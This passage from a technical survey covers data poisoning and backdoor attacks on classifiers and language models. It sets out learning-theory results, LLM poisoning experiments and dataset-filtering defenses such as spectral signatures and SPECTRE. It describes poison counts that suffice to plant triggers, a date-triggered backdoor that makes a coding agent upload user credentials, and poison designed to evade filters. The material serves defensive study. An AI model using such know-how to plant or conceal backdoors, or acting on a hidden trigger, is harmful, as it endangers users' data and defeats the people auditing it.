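Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by asking the user how complicated the true function could be. The attacker can add up to b examples. The learner returns a label and a complexity level, and the label is correct if the attacker stayed within b and the true function is simpler than that level. In one of their examples, the inputs are points on a line, and complexity is the number of times the label switches along it. With b = 0, the learner labels a test point plus, which is correct if the true function has fewer than nine switches.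 With b = 3, the label is still plus, but it is guaranteed only if the true function has fewer than four switches. With b = 7, the label becomes minus, and the guarantee holds only if the true function never switches.

Another of their measures works even if the class contains every possible function. It counts a function as simple if its boundary is far from the test input. For b = 20 and two labels, the learner measures the distance from the test image to the 21st nearest training image with each label. If the 21st nearest "not a truck" is at distance 5 and the 21st nearest "truck" is at distance 2, it answers "truck". This answer is correct if the attacker added at most 20 images and the true boundary is more than 2 away from the test image. Unlike the ordinary nearest-neighbor rule, this learner does not change its answer because of one mislabeled copy of the test image. But the user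 has to choose a measure of distance and judge how far real trucks are from everything else.

For the switches on a line, Blum and Saless also calculate how many clean examples the learner needs. If the true function has c switches and no two are too close together, the learner needs on the order of (b + 1)c/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to give a guaranteed answer on all but a share ε of inputs. For eight switches and ε = 1%, that is about 17,000 examples for b = 20 and 400,000 for b = 500. The learner can compute its guarantees efficiently for these measures, but in general it has to solve a new optimization problem for each test input, which can take a very large amount of computation.

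## When a model class has room for a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a spam filter only if the hypothesis class contains a function that classifies ordinary mail correctly but misclassifies watermarked mail. Manoj and Blum quantified this condition and proved that the resulting number determines whether a backdoor attack can succeed.

They assume that some function in the class, the true function, labels every ordinary input correctly. A patch function takes an input and returns an altered one, such as the same email with a watermark. The alteration may be easy to see, but it must not change the true label.

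The attacker picks a patch and a target label, say "not spam", and adds m random spam messages with that patch and label to the training set. This attacker removes nothing, so every clean example stays. The attack succeeds if

- some function in the class makes no mistakes on the clean and poisoned examples together, and
- however many clean examples there are, ERM returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that calls at least a share 1 − ε of patched spam "not spam".

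The training error is then zero, and with enough clean examples the model is also accurate on ordinary mail.

### Memorization capacity

Fix the true function and the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which there are k disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, the class contains a function that

- gives the label bᵢ to every input in Xᵢ, for each i, and
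- agrees with the true function on a random ordinary input with probability 1.

The memorization capacity k is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that the class can label arbitrarily without losing any accuracy on ordinary data. It is between 0 and the VC dimension d, because one point from each of the k sets gives k points that the class can label in every possible way. It measures how much of the class's whole capacity, given by d, the user's task leaves unused. For a given attack, only sets that an allowed patch can produce count, such as all spam messages with a certain watermark.

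If the capacity for these sets is at least 1, the attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples of order

m = (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A capacity of 1 means that the class contains a function that is right on ordinary mail and calls all watermarked spam "not spam". This function makes no mistakes on the training set, so ERM must also return a function that makes none, though perhaps a different one. The poisoned examples are a random sample of watermarked spam with a consistent label, as PAC learning requires, so any function in the class that fits enough of them will also call nearly all other watermarked spam "not spam". One model thus learns both the user's task and the attacker's, provided there are enough examples of each. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once.

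If the capacity is zero, the attack is impossible. Suppose the attack could reach any accuracy the attacker wanted while the model's error on ordinary mail became as small as the user wanted. If watermarked spam made up a share p of ordinary mail, the model would be wrong on nearly all of that share, so its error could not fall much below p. Watermarked spam must therefore have probability zero in ordinary mail. The true function and the backdoored one then agree on ordinary mail but label watermarked spam differently, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

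The impossibility result rules out only attacks that work to any desired accuracy, so a backdoor with a rare trigger can still succeed. Suppose one ordinary message in a million is spam that happens to carry the watermark. The capacity for that trigger is zero, but 50,000 clean messages have a 95% chance of including no such message, in which case nothing in the training set contradicts the poison. With 500 poisoned messages in the training set, ERM would need more than 500 clean counterexamples to reject the backdoor, which would take about 500 million clean messages.

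### Where the room comes from

A linear spam filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it uses 1,000 features, but ordinary mail varies in only 50 dimensions. With d features and data that fill s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 950 here. One feature might count a special character that never appears in ordinary mail, so its weight has no effect on ordinary scores. If those scores lie between −10 and 10, and positive scores mean spam, a weight of −20 ensures that adding one such character to an ordinary message lowers its score to −10 or less. The same construction works for any model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features, if one of them is always zero on ordinary data.

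When there are many more features than the task needs, the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. A random direction of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of only about √(s/d) within the s dimensions of ordinary mail. For s = 50, this is 0.22 with 1,000 features and 0.007 with a million. If this component is shorter than the margin, the minimum distance between ordinary inputs and the true boundary, adding the direction cannot change an input's true label, so it is a valid trigger. For a margin of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, Manoj and Blum's theorem requires roughly 43,000 features, before constant factors.

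The capacity can also be zero. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disk, the true boundary is a line through the center, and the learner chooses among lines through the center. Turning the line by one degree changes the labels in two thin wedges that together cover 0.56% of the disk. Every line other than the true one mislabels part of the disk, and a user with enough test data can measure the error. The same holds for flat boundaries in any number of dimensions if the possible inputs form a convex body and every small ball inside it has positive probability. Photographs do not meet this condition, because random pixel values almost never produce a picture of anything.

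Even when the data fill the whole space, a model class richer than the task requires can leave room for a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches eight times along the interval, and the learner allows up to 20 switches. Changing the label of a single point inside a stretch of constant label uses two switches, so the learner can relabel at least (20 − 8)/2 = 6 points of the attacker's choice. Each point has probability zero, so the model loses no accuracy. A learner limited to eight switches would have none left for this construction, but the defender would have to know that eight is enough. Blum and Saless ask the user for a limit of this kind.

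### A count instead of a fraction

The number of poisoned examples, m, depends on the VC dimension d, the success rate and the permitted chance of failure δ, but not on the size of the clean set or the capacity. The capacity determines whether an attack is possible and how many triggers fit. For d = 100, a success rate of 90% and δ = 1%, m is about 1,050, before constant factors. That is about 2% of a training set of 50,000 and 0.002% of one of 50 million. A defender who collects more clean data can therefore shrink the poisoned fraction, and the error bounds in terms of η, to almost nothing without stopping the attack.

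The formula gives a number of examples that is enough for the attacker, but fewer may also work. It is not very informative for large networks. If a network can fit any labeling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension alone makes m at least 500,000. Manoj and Blum caution that VC-dimension arguments do not explain how neural networks generalize. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters for a network.

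In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times.

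Each poisoned document contained genuine text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

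The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. They fitted a formula in which the required number grows like log log n, where n is the dataset size. That quantity rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 over this range, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect, and changing it moved the required number from 20 to 90.

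### Later tests on language models

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of backdoor also depends on the number of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned a model that carries out software tasks so that, once the system date reached 2026, it would also run a command that uploads the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, predicted whether the model learned the backdoor. But the threshold was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so this is a weaker test of whether the amount of clean data matters than the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, which varied it a hundredfold.

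Clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When there were more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. This fits the idea that the training set contains two learning problems, and that with too few clean examples the model does not learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

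The required number also varies with the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small add-on sets of weights for a pretrained model, reports about 23 examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 for one with 7 billion. A defender therefore cannot use 250, or any other figure from one experiment, as a general safety threshold.

The poisoned fraction still matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the pretraining text, though they did not test a backdoor. The models' loss when predicting clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction.

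It is less clear whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor from a 6.9-billion-parameter model by training it on 2,000 German questions answered in English, but that training targeted the behavior they had planted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had acquired in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

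Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived later training on clean data, and did so more strongly in larger models. With the most effective poison and trigger, a model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of triggered prompts, and a model with 4 billion parameters did so on 93%. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times what the 250 documents contained. All the models read the same amount of text, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their fraction of the text.

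A smaller model can retain more of the effect of poisoning than a larger one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from planted public comments to prefer one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

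### Outside the assumptions

ERM, as the theorems use it, depends only on which examples are in the training set, while neural network training also depends on their order. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. A learner that picked any function with no mistakes on the full training set, including the poison, would still have had the backdoor.

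The theorems also assume that every clean label is correct. If 1% of the labels on 50,000 clean images are wrong, a modest class may contain no function that fits all the training data. ERM may then return a function that fits a few more of the wrong labels instead of one that fits the poison. The attack may still work, but the formula for m no longer follows from the proof.

Manoj and Blum also assume that the learner has the full list of patches that the attacker might use. They make this assumption for their results on defenses, including the near-equivalence of filtering out the poison and learning a model that resists it. A real defender seldom has such a list.

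Even partial knowledge of this kind can help, as their example with a margin shows. Suppose the true boundary is flat, every clean input lies at least γ away from it, and a patch moves an input by less than γ. The learner considers only weight vectors of length at most 1/γ and requires a score of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for everything else. The true boundary meets these requirements on clean data. A patch changes a message's score by less than (1/γ) × γ = 1, so a spam message that scored at least 1 still scores above 0 after it is patched, while its false label requires a score of −1 or less.

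With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weight vector meets all the requirements, so the learner can detect that something is wrong with the data. If inputs have length at most 1 and γ = 0.1, about 650 examples of each kind are enough for 99% confidence, ignoring constant factors. An attacker who uses fewer may avoid detection, but any spam message that the model scores at 1 or more will still be classified as spam after patching.

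The learner does not identify which examples to delete, and accidental labeling errors can set off the same alarm. The defender must also know γ. A trigger longer than the margin can evade the defense. For example, the random direction described earlier has length 1, and a weight vector of length 10 can give it a score of −10, enough to outweigh many ordinary spam scores.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the memorization capacity of a deep network. Manoj and Blum ran trials on handwritten digits, and Manoj (2025) revisits them with neural networks in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, but the trials measure how poison affects the training loss. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior intact is evidence that a network has room for at least one trigger. A network may have room even if an attack fails, since the same kinds of model that resisted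 100 poisoned documents learned the backdoor from 250.

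## Filtering a dataset with robust statistics and spectral signatures

A defender who holds the training data can try to delete the poison before training. Checking examples one at a time for anything unusual works badly when each example has many features. The better methods come from robust statistics and grew out of the simpler problem of estimating the mean of a set of points after an attacker has replaced some of them.

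### Why poison that moves the mean raises the variance

Suppose clean points in 100 dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution centered at zero, with variance 1 in every direction. A point's distance from the center is the square root of the sum of its 100 squared coordinates, which average 1 each, so it is nearly always close to √100 = 10. An attacker who controls 5% of the points puts them all 10 units from the center in the same direction. Each of these points is at an ordinary distance, so a defender who deletes unusually distant points will not find them. But together they shift the mean of the data by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

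Taking the median of each coordinate keeps the error in each one to about η, but over d coordinates these errors can add up to η√d, which is again 0.5 here. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that most natural extensions of the median to many dimensions have the same weakness. Tukey's median avoids it, but no one knows a fast way to compute it.

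The poisoned points stand out only in the direction they share. The variance in that direction is now

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7,

while in every other direction it is still about 1. With 5,000 points, chance alone would raise the largest variance of clean data to only about 1.3.

The same reasoning works for any attack on the mean. If a share η of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average δ/η out in that direction. They add at least about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance in that direction, which is 5 for δ = 0.5 and η = 5%. The attacker can hide the poisoned points by scattering them in random directions, but then their effects on the mean mostly cancel. If 250 of the 5,000 points lie 10 units out in random directions, they typically move the mean by about 0.03.

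### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, used this observation to build efficient estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a general version of the filter:

1. Calculate the mean of the points and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
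2. If that variance is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score, the square of its distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Take the share η of points with the highest scores. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and delete those of them that reach it.
5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining points.

In the example, each poisoned point scores (10 − 0.5)², or about 90, while hardly any clean point scores above 18. The poisoned points therefore have the top 5% of scores. Because their scores are all equal, the first round deletes all of them, and the filter stops at the next check.

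In real data, some clean points usually have high scores too. But as long as the largest variance is well above its clean level, the poisoned points account for at least half of the total score in step 4. A point's chance of deletion is proportional to its score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. It can therefore delete only a limited number of clean points before no poisoned points are left. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the attacker and the filter together remove at most a share 6η of the clean points.

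The variance that remains when the filter stops gives a bound on the error. The proof requires the clean data to be stable, which means that after the removal of any share η of them,

- the mean in every direction is still within δ of the true mean, and
- the variance in every direction is still within δ²/η of 1.

If the largest remaining variance is 1 + λ, the error in the calculated mean is at most on the order of δ + √(ηλ). The defender can measure λ, but δ depends on an assumption about clean data, which the defender does not have.

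### How accurate the mean becomes

If the defender assumes only that the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√η. This takes about d/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the error drops to the order of

η√(log(1/η)),

with about d/η² examples. For σ = 1 and η = 1%, these errors are 0.1 and 0.02, before constant factors. They are the same in 10 dimensions as in 10,000, provided the defender has enough data.

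The larger error is unavoidable under the weaker assumption. A share η of the clean points could lie σ/√η from the mean in one direction without pushing the variance above σ². If the attacker replaces them with ordinary-looking points, the mean moves by η × σ/√η = σ√η, and the remaining data show no trace of the change. Gaussian data have few points that far from the mean, so the attacker gains less by removing them. The best possible error for Gaussian data is of order η, and the extra logarithmic factor appears to be unavoidable for fast algorithms.

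Lai, Rao and Vempala found another efficient estimator at about the same time, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). Their algorithm first deletes the extremely distant points, which brings the total variance over all directions close to that of clean data. The half of the directions with the smallest variance must then have nearly the same variance as clean data, so the ordinary mean is reliable there. The algorithm repeats this on the other half until few directions are left. Its error for Gaussian data has an extra factor of √(log d), which is about 2.9 for d = 4,096.

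Even when the estimated mean is accurate, the filter may have kept poisoned points that have little effect on it, and these can still teach a classifier wrong labels. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended filtering to classification under nasty noise. Its filter deletes inputs on which some low-degree polynomial takes much larger values than it would on clean data. If such polynomials approximate the class of classifiers well, and the input distribution is known and not too heavy-tailed, the learner's error is at most 2η plus any chosen excess. This matches the best rate for deterministic models, but a bound on average error does not rule out a backdoor.

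### Filtering the gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to the training examples' gradients instead of to the inputs. An example's gradient lists how the model's loss on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. Once the learner has fitted a model, these gradients average to about zero. If the poison has pulled the parameters away from the values that clean data would give, the poisoned gradients must be large and point in a similar direction to balance the clean ones. Sever fits the model, runs one round of the filter on the gradients, and repeats both steps until the filter deletes nothing.

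The proof assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for all parameters the learner might choose. It also assumes that the average gradient of the clean examples is close to the average over the distribution they come from. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns parameters at which the true average gradient is of order σ√η or less, plus any imprecision in the base learner. Small changes to these parameters would hardly improve the model on clean data. If the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global minimum, the model's loss is also close to the best possible.

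For linear classifiers, with on the order of d/η examples and some conditions on the inputs, the loss is guaranteed to be within about η^(1/4) of the best possible. This guarantee is fairly weak, since even at η = 1% the allowed gap is about 0.32, before constant and logarithmic factors.

The guarantee does not rule out a backdoor either. The linear spam filter with a large negative weight on an unused character has the same loss on ordinary mail as a clean filter, so both can satisfy the theorem. A neural network's loss is not convex, so a poor model can also have a gradient of zero, and the theorem doesn't even guarantee good accuracy on clean data.

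Sever did well in tests against attacks on accuracy. The researchers trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, each with 5,116 features. Without poison, its test error was 3%. With 1% poison, the worst attack they found raised Sever's error to 7.3%, while the worst errors of the other defenses ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Those defenses included deleting the examples with the largest loss or the greatest distance from the mean.

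With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5% because the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. Sever could detect these emails only after deleting other poisoned emails and refitting the model. Two rounds kept the error at 7% or less on 42 of 48 attacks, and a third round brought the other six down to at most 7.4%. In these tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the data for a fixed number of rounds. Their theorem covers a different version, which uses a random threshold and a stopping rule.

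### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried methods of this kind on backdoors in image networks and found that they did not reliably detect the poison. They had more success with the network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers calculates for each image. The poisoned images with a given label all carry the trigger, which alone is enough to predict that label. Training therefore tends to amplify the trigger's effect on the features and move the poisoned images away from the clean ones. The spectral signature is the trace this leaves in the direction of greatest variance. The researchers could not detect a signature in the raw pixels, because clean images differ too much from one another there.

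The images with one label now form a mixture of clean and poisoned images. Let ρ be the poisoned share of this class, which is larger than η if the attacker puts all the poison under one label. For example, 500 images added to a class of 5,000 give ρ = 9.1%, although they are only 1% of the whole training set. Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if there is a threshold t such that, along the direction of greatest variance in the mixture,

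- less than a share ρ of the clean images lie farther than t from the mixture's mean, and
- less than a share ρ of the poisoned images lie closer than t.

Their lemma gives a condition for this. If the features of each group have variance at most σ² in every direction, the groups are separable when the distance between their means is at least

σ√(6/ρ).

In the proof, a large distance between the means makes the direction of greatest variance point roughly from one mean to the other, as in the 100-dimensional example. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then limits the overlap along that direction.

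The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer. In a class with 5,000 clean images, it is about 8σ for 500 poisoned images, 11σ for 250, and 39σ for 20. Even when the poisoned and clean images are separable, a filter at the right threshold could keep up to 11 of 250 poisoned images and delete up to 238 clean ones.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the 100-dimensional example, the distance is 10 and the lemma requires 11, yet the filter makes no mistakes. The method can also work on a trained network whose features don't meet the condition. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added images of planes labeled "bird", which shifted the mean of the bird features by 6.2. If they added 500 planes, the mean of the plane features was about 68 from the mean of the real bird features. The published singular values imply that the bird features had a standard deviation of about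 17 in their most variable direction, so the lemma would require a distance of about 137.

### Removing the poison from CIFAR-10

The defender runs the procedure on every class, because they do not know which label the attacker has chosen:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the features of all images with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance, and score each image by the square of its position along it.
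4. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The factor of 1.5 allows for clean images with high scores. The defender still needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned images in a class. If a class contains 500 poisoned images and the bound is 250, the filter deletes only 375 images from that class and misses at least 125 poisoned ones. If the bound is 500, the filter deletes 7,500 images over ten classes, including at least 7,000 clean ones, or 14% of the clean data. In the experiments, this had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between about 92% and 93% on ordinary test images.

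The table gives some results for CIFAR-10. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's label. The last column gives the same share for a network trained without poison.

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
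| bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the filter missed 57 poisoned images, but these were too few for the new network to learn the backdoor. The filter worked better when the attack was stronger, presumably because a network that relies more on the trigger separates the poisoned images more clearly.

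Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs under the label "pets". The difference between cats and dogs adds variance, which could have hidden the signature. In the eight runs with poisoned car images labeled "pets", the filter still removed every poisoned image.

### Why whitening helps

Other researchers soon found backdoors that the spectral filter missed. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used the same dataset and kind of network, with trucks labeled "deer" and a single altered pixel as the trigger. The filter removed the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images but failed with 250, although it had worked with 250 in Tran and colleagues' tests of other triggers and labels.

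They traced the failures to the uneven variance of clean features. Suppose the clean points in the 100-dimensional example have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in the others. The poison still lies 10 units out in one of the low-variance directions and raises the variance there to 5.7. The direction of greatest variance is now the one with variance 100, in which the poisoned points look ordinary, so the spectral filter deletes clean points.

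Whitening corrects this by rescaling the data so that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction. The noisy direction shrinks by a factor of 10, and the poisoned direction becomes the one with the greatest variance. But the defender has to estimate the variance of the clean points from data that include the poison. If they simply used the variance of all the data, they would also shrink the poisoned direction from 5.7 to 1, and the signature would disappear. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate. It works in five steps on the features of the suspect class:

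1. Keep only the k directions in which the features vary the most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean features with a filter like the one for the mean. The covariance describes the variance in every direction.
3. Whiten the features with these estimates.
4. Score each image and delete 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

The score in step 4 handles poison that is spread over several directions, as happens when different poisoned images carry different triggers. If h is the whitened feature vector of an image and Σ the covariance of all the whitened features, the score is

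hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance. With α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score depends more on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues set α = 4. In a test with 500 images carrying one trigger, this score left no poisoned images in the data, while scoring by the direction of greatest variance alone left 118.

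The choice of k also matters. SPECTRE worked well only with 55 or fewer directions in one experiment, and only with 85 or more in another. It therefore tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average score after whitening, because a high score would indicate that the filter has found a distinct group. It compares classes in the same way to find the attacker's label, which it identified correctly in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

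The next table compares attack success after each defense, for triggers that consist of altered pixels.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral filter | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| one | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| one | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| three | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral filter made the backdoor stronger. It deleted clean images and kept the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the class went up.

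The robust estimate in step 2 accounts for much of the improvement. In a test with 250 poisoned images that carried a faint wave pattern, the filter caught 2 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

### What the theorems leave unproved

The spectral lemma proves that the filter can separate two groups of features if their means are far apart. No theorem guarantees that training a neural network on poisoned data will produce such groups, though Tran and colleagues give an intuitive argument and experimental evidence that it does. The finite-dataset version of their lemma also needs on the order of d·log n/ρ examples in the class. With the 4,096 features that Hayase and colleagues used and 250 poisoned images, that is over 700,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000.

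SPECTRE relies on a theorem about robust covariance estimation, which assumes that the clean features are Gaussian. The theorem guarantees an accurate covariance estimate, but not that the poisoned images will stand out after whitening. It requires on the order of k²/ρ² examples, or about 160,000 for k = 20 directions and a poisoned fraction ρ of 5%, which is again far more than a class contains. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* claims the first theoretical justification for a defense that uses SPECTRE, but only in a simplified setting. Its defense also trains a second model and stops early, so the proof does not cover the filter alone.

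An attacker who knows how the defender trains can exploit this gap by designing poison whose features stay close to those of clean images while the network still learns the trigger. The attacker also influences the features that the filter measures, because the defender gets them from a network trained on the poisoned data. Whether any filter could find such poison is a separate question about what can be inferred from the data themselves.

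Failures appeared within a year of the first results. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks (2019)* describes a test in which researchers poisoned 100 of the 800 images in a class and told the defender which class it was. The spectral filter deleted 135 images. For most pairs of labels, none of the deleted images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter caught almost half of the poisoned ones. SPECTRE has had mixed results. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation (2023)*, it separated poisoned from clean data on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but its accuracy was never above 50% on STL10, another image benchmark.

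More recent evaluations cover other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection (2025)* applies the filter to code models, where every attack tested reached 100% success, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. *CatBack (2025)* reports that the filter failed in more than 75% of cases on tabular data, even with the most favorable settings. In *Checkerboard (2026)*, the filter found none of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but flagged 15% of the clean ones.

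All of these except the study of program code introduce new attacks, so the researchers had a reason to present cases in which the filter fails. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection (2026)* is harder to discount, because it tests its own defense and uses poison that was not designed to evade it. With 10% poison on CIFAR-10, the spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.545. This is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A second detector, which looks for clusters in the features, found no poison. The researchers say they cannot explain the failure. A defender therefore can't count on the filter even against an attacker who makes no effort to evade it.

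### Signs that a filter has failed

The distribution of the scores is more informative than the number of deleted images, because the spectral filter and SPECTRE delete 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison whether or not there is any. When SPECTRE works, the deleted images usually form a separate group with much higher scores than the rest. If the scores instead fall off smoothly, with no gap near the cutoff, the filter may have deleted only the most unusual clean images. A class with no poison produces the same smooth decline, so this pattern gives no reason for confidence either way.

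The defender can also repeat the calculation after deleting images. If the variance in some direction is still far above what clean data should produce, the stopping condition has not been met and the bound on the mean remains weak. A new group of high scores after retraining is another warning, since the hidden emails in Sever appeared this way. For a neural network, however, normal variance proves little, because poison that mixes with the clean features does not raise it.

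Inspecting the deleted images helps if the attacker has used false labels. If the filter deleted 375 images from the "deer" class, a few dozen trucks among them would show that it had found poisoned images, while 375 genuine deer would suggest that it had missed them. But some attackers use images that match their labels. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack with 125 poisoned images that really did look like deer, and in one version the spectral filter deleted only one of them. Someone checking the labels would have found nothing wrong with either the deleted images or the 124 poisoned images that remained.

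A defender can measure the filter's detection rate by adding images with their own trigger to the training set and counting how many the filter deletes. A filter that misses most of them is unlikely to be reliable against an attacker. Even if it deletes them all, the result applies only to triggers that affect the features in a similar way.

Accuracy on ordinary test images does not show whether a filter has failed to remove a backdoor. In the pixel experiments of Hayase and colleagues, this accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% whether a filter eliminated the backdoor or strengthened it.

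## When poisoned examples can be told from clean ones at all

The filters based on spectral signatures sometimes deleted clean images and kept the poison. A better statistic might have detected some of that poison, but other poison cannot be detected with any statistic computed from the training set. To identify it, a defender must know something about the clean data or the attack that the training set does not reveal.

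In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat is a trigger because someone added it on purpose. If the photographers had happened to photograph many cats wearing hats, the training set and the resulting network could have been the same.

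An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in unpoisoned models. A detector that flags every feature strongly tied to one label will therefore flag natural features such as antlers, but exempting natural-looking features would let it miss planted triggers such as hats.

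Every inspection method settles this ambiguity with an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. The spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean images separate in a network's internal features. Methods that search for a small trigger fail if the trigger is as large as a hat. A defense by Jin, Sun and Rinard assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, but an attacker can get around it with suitable, correctly labeled images.

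### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat", and its support is the set of training examples that have it. Suppose the defender trains many networks on random halves of the data. Let g(k) be the average margin on held-out examples with the feature, for networks whose half contained exactly k examples with it. The margin is the score of the example's given label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature at k is

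s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the amount that one more such example adds.

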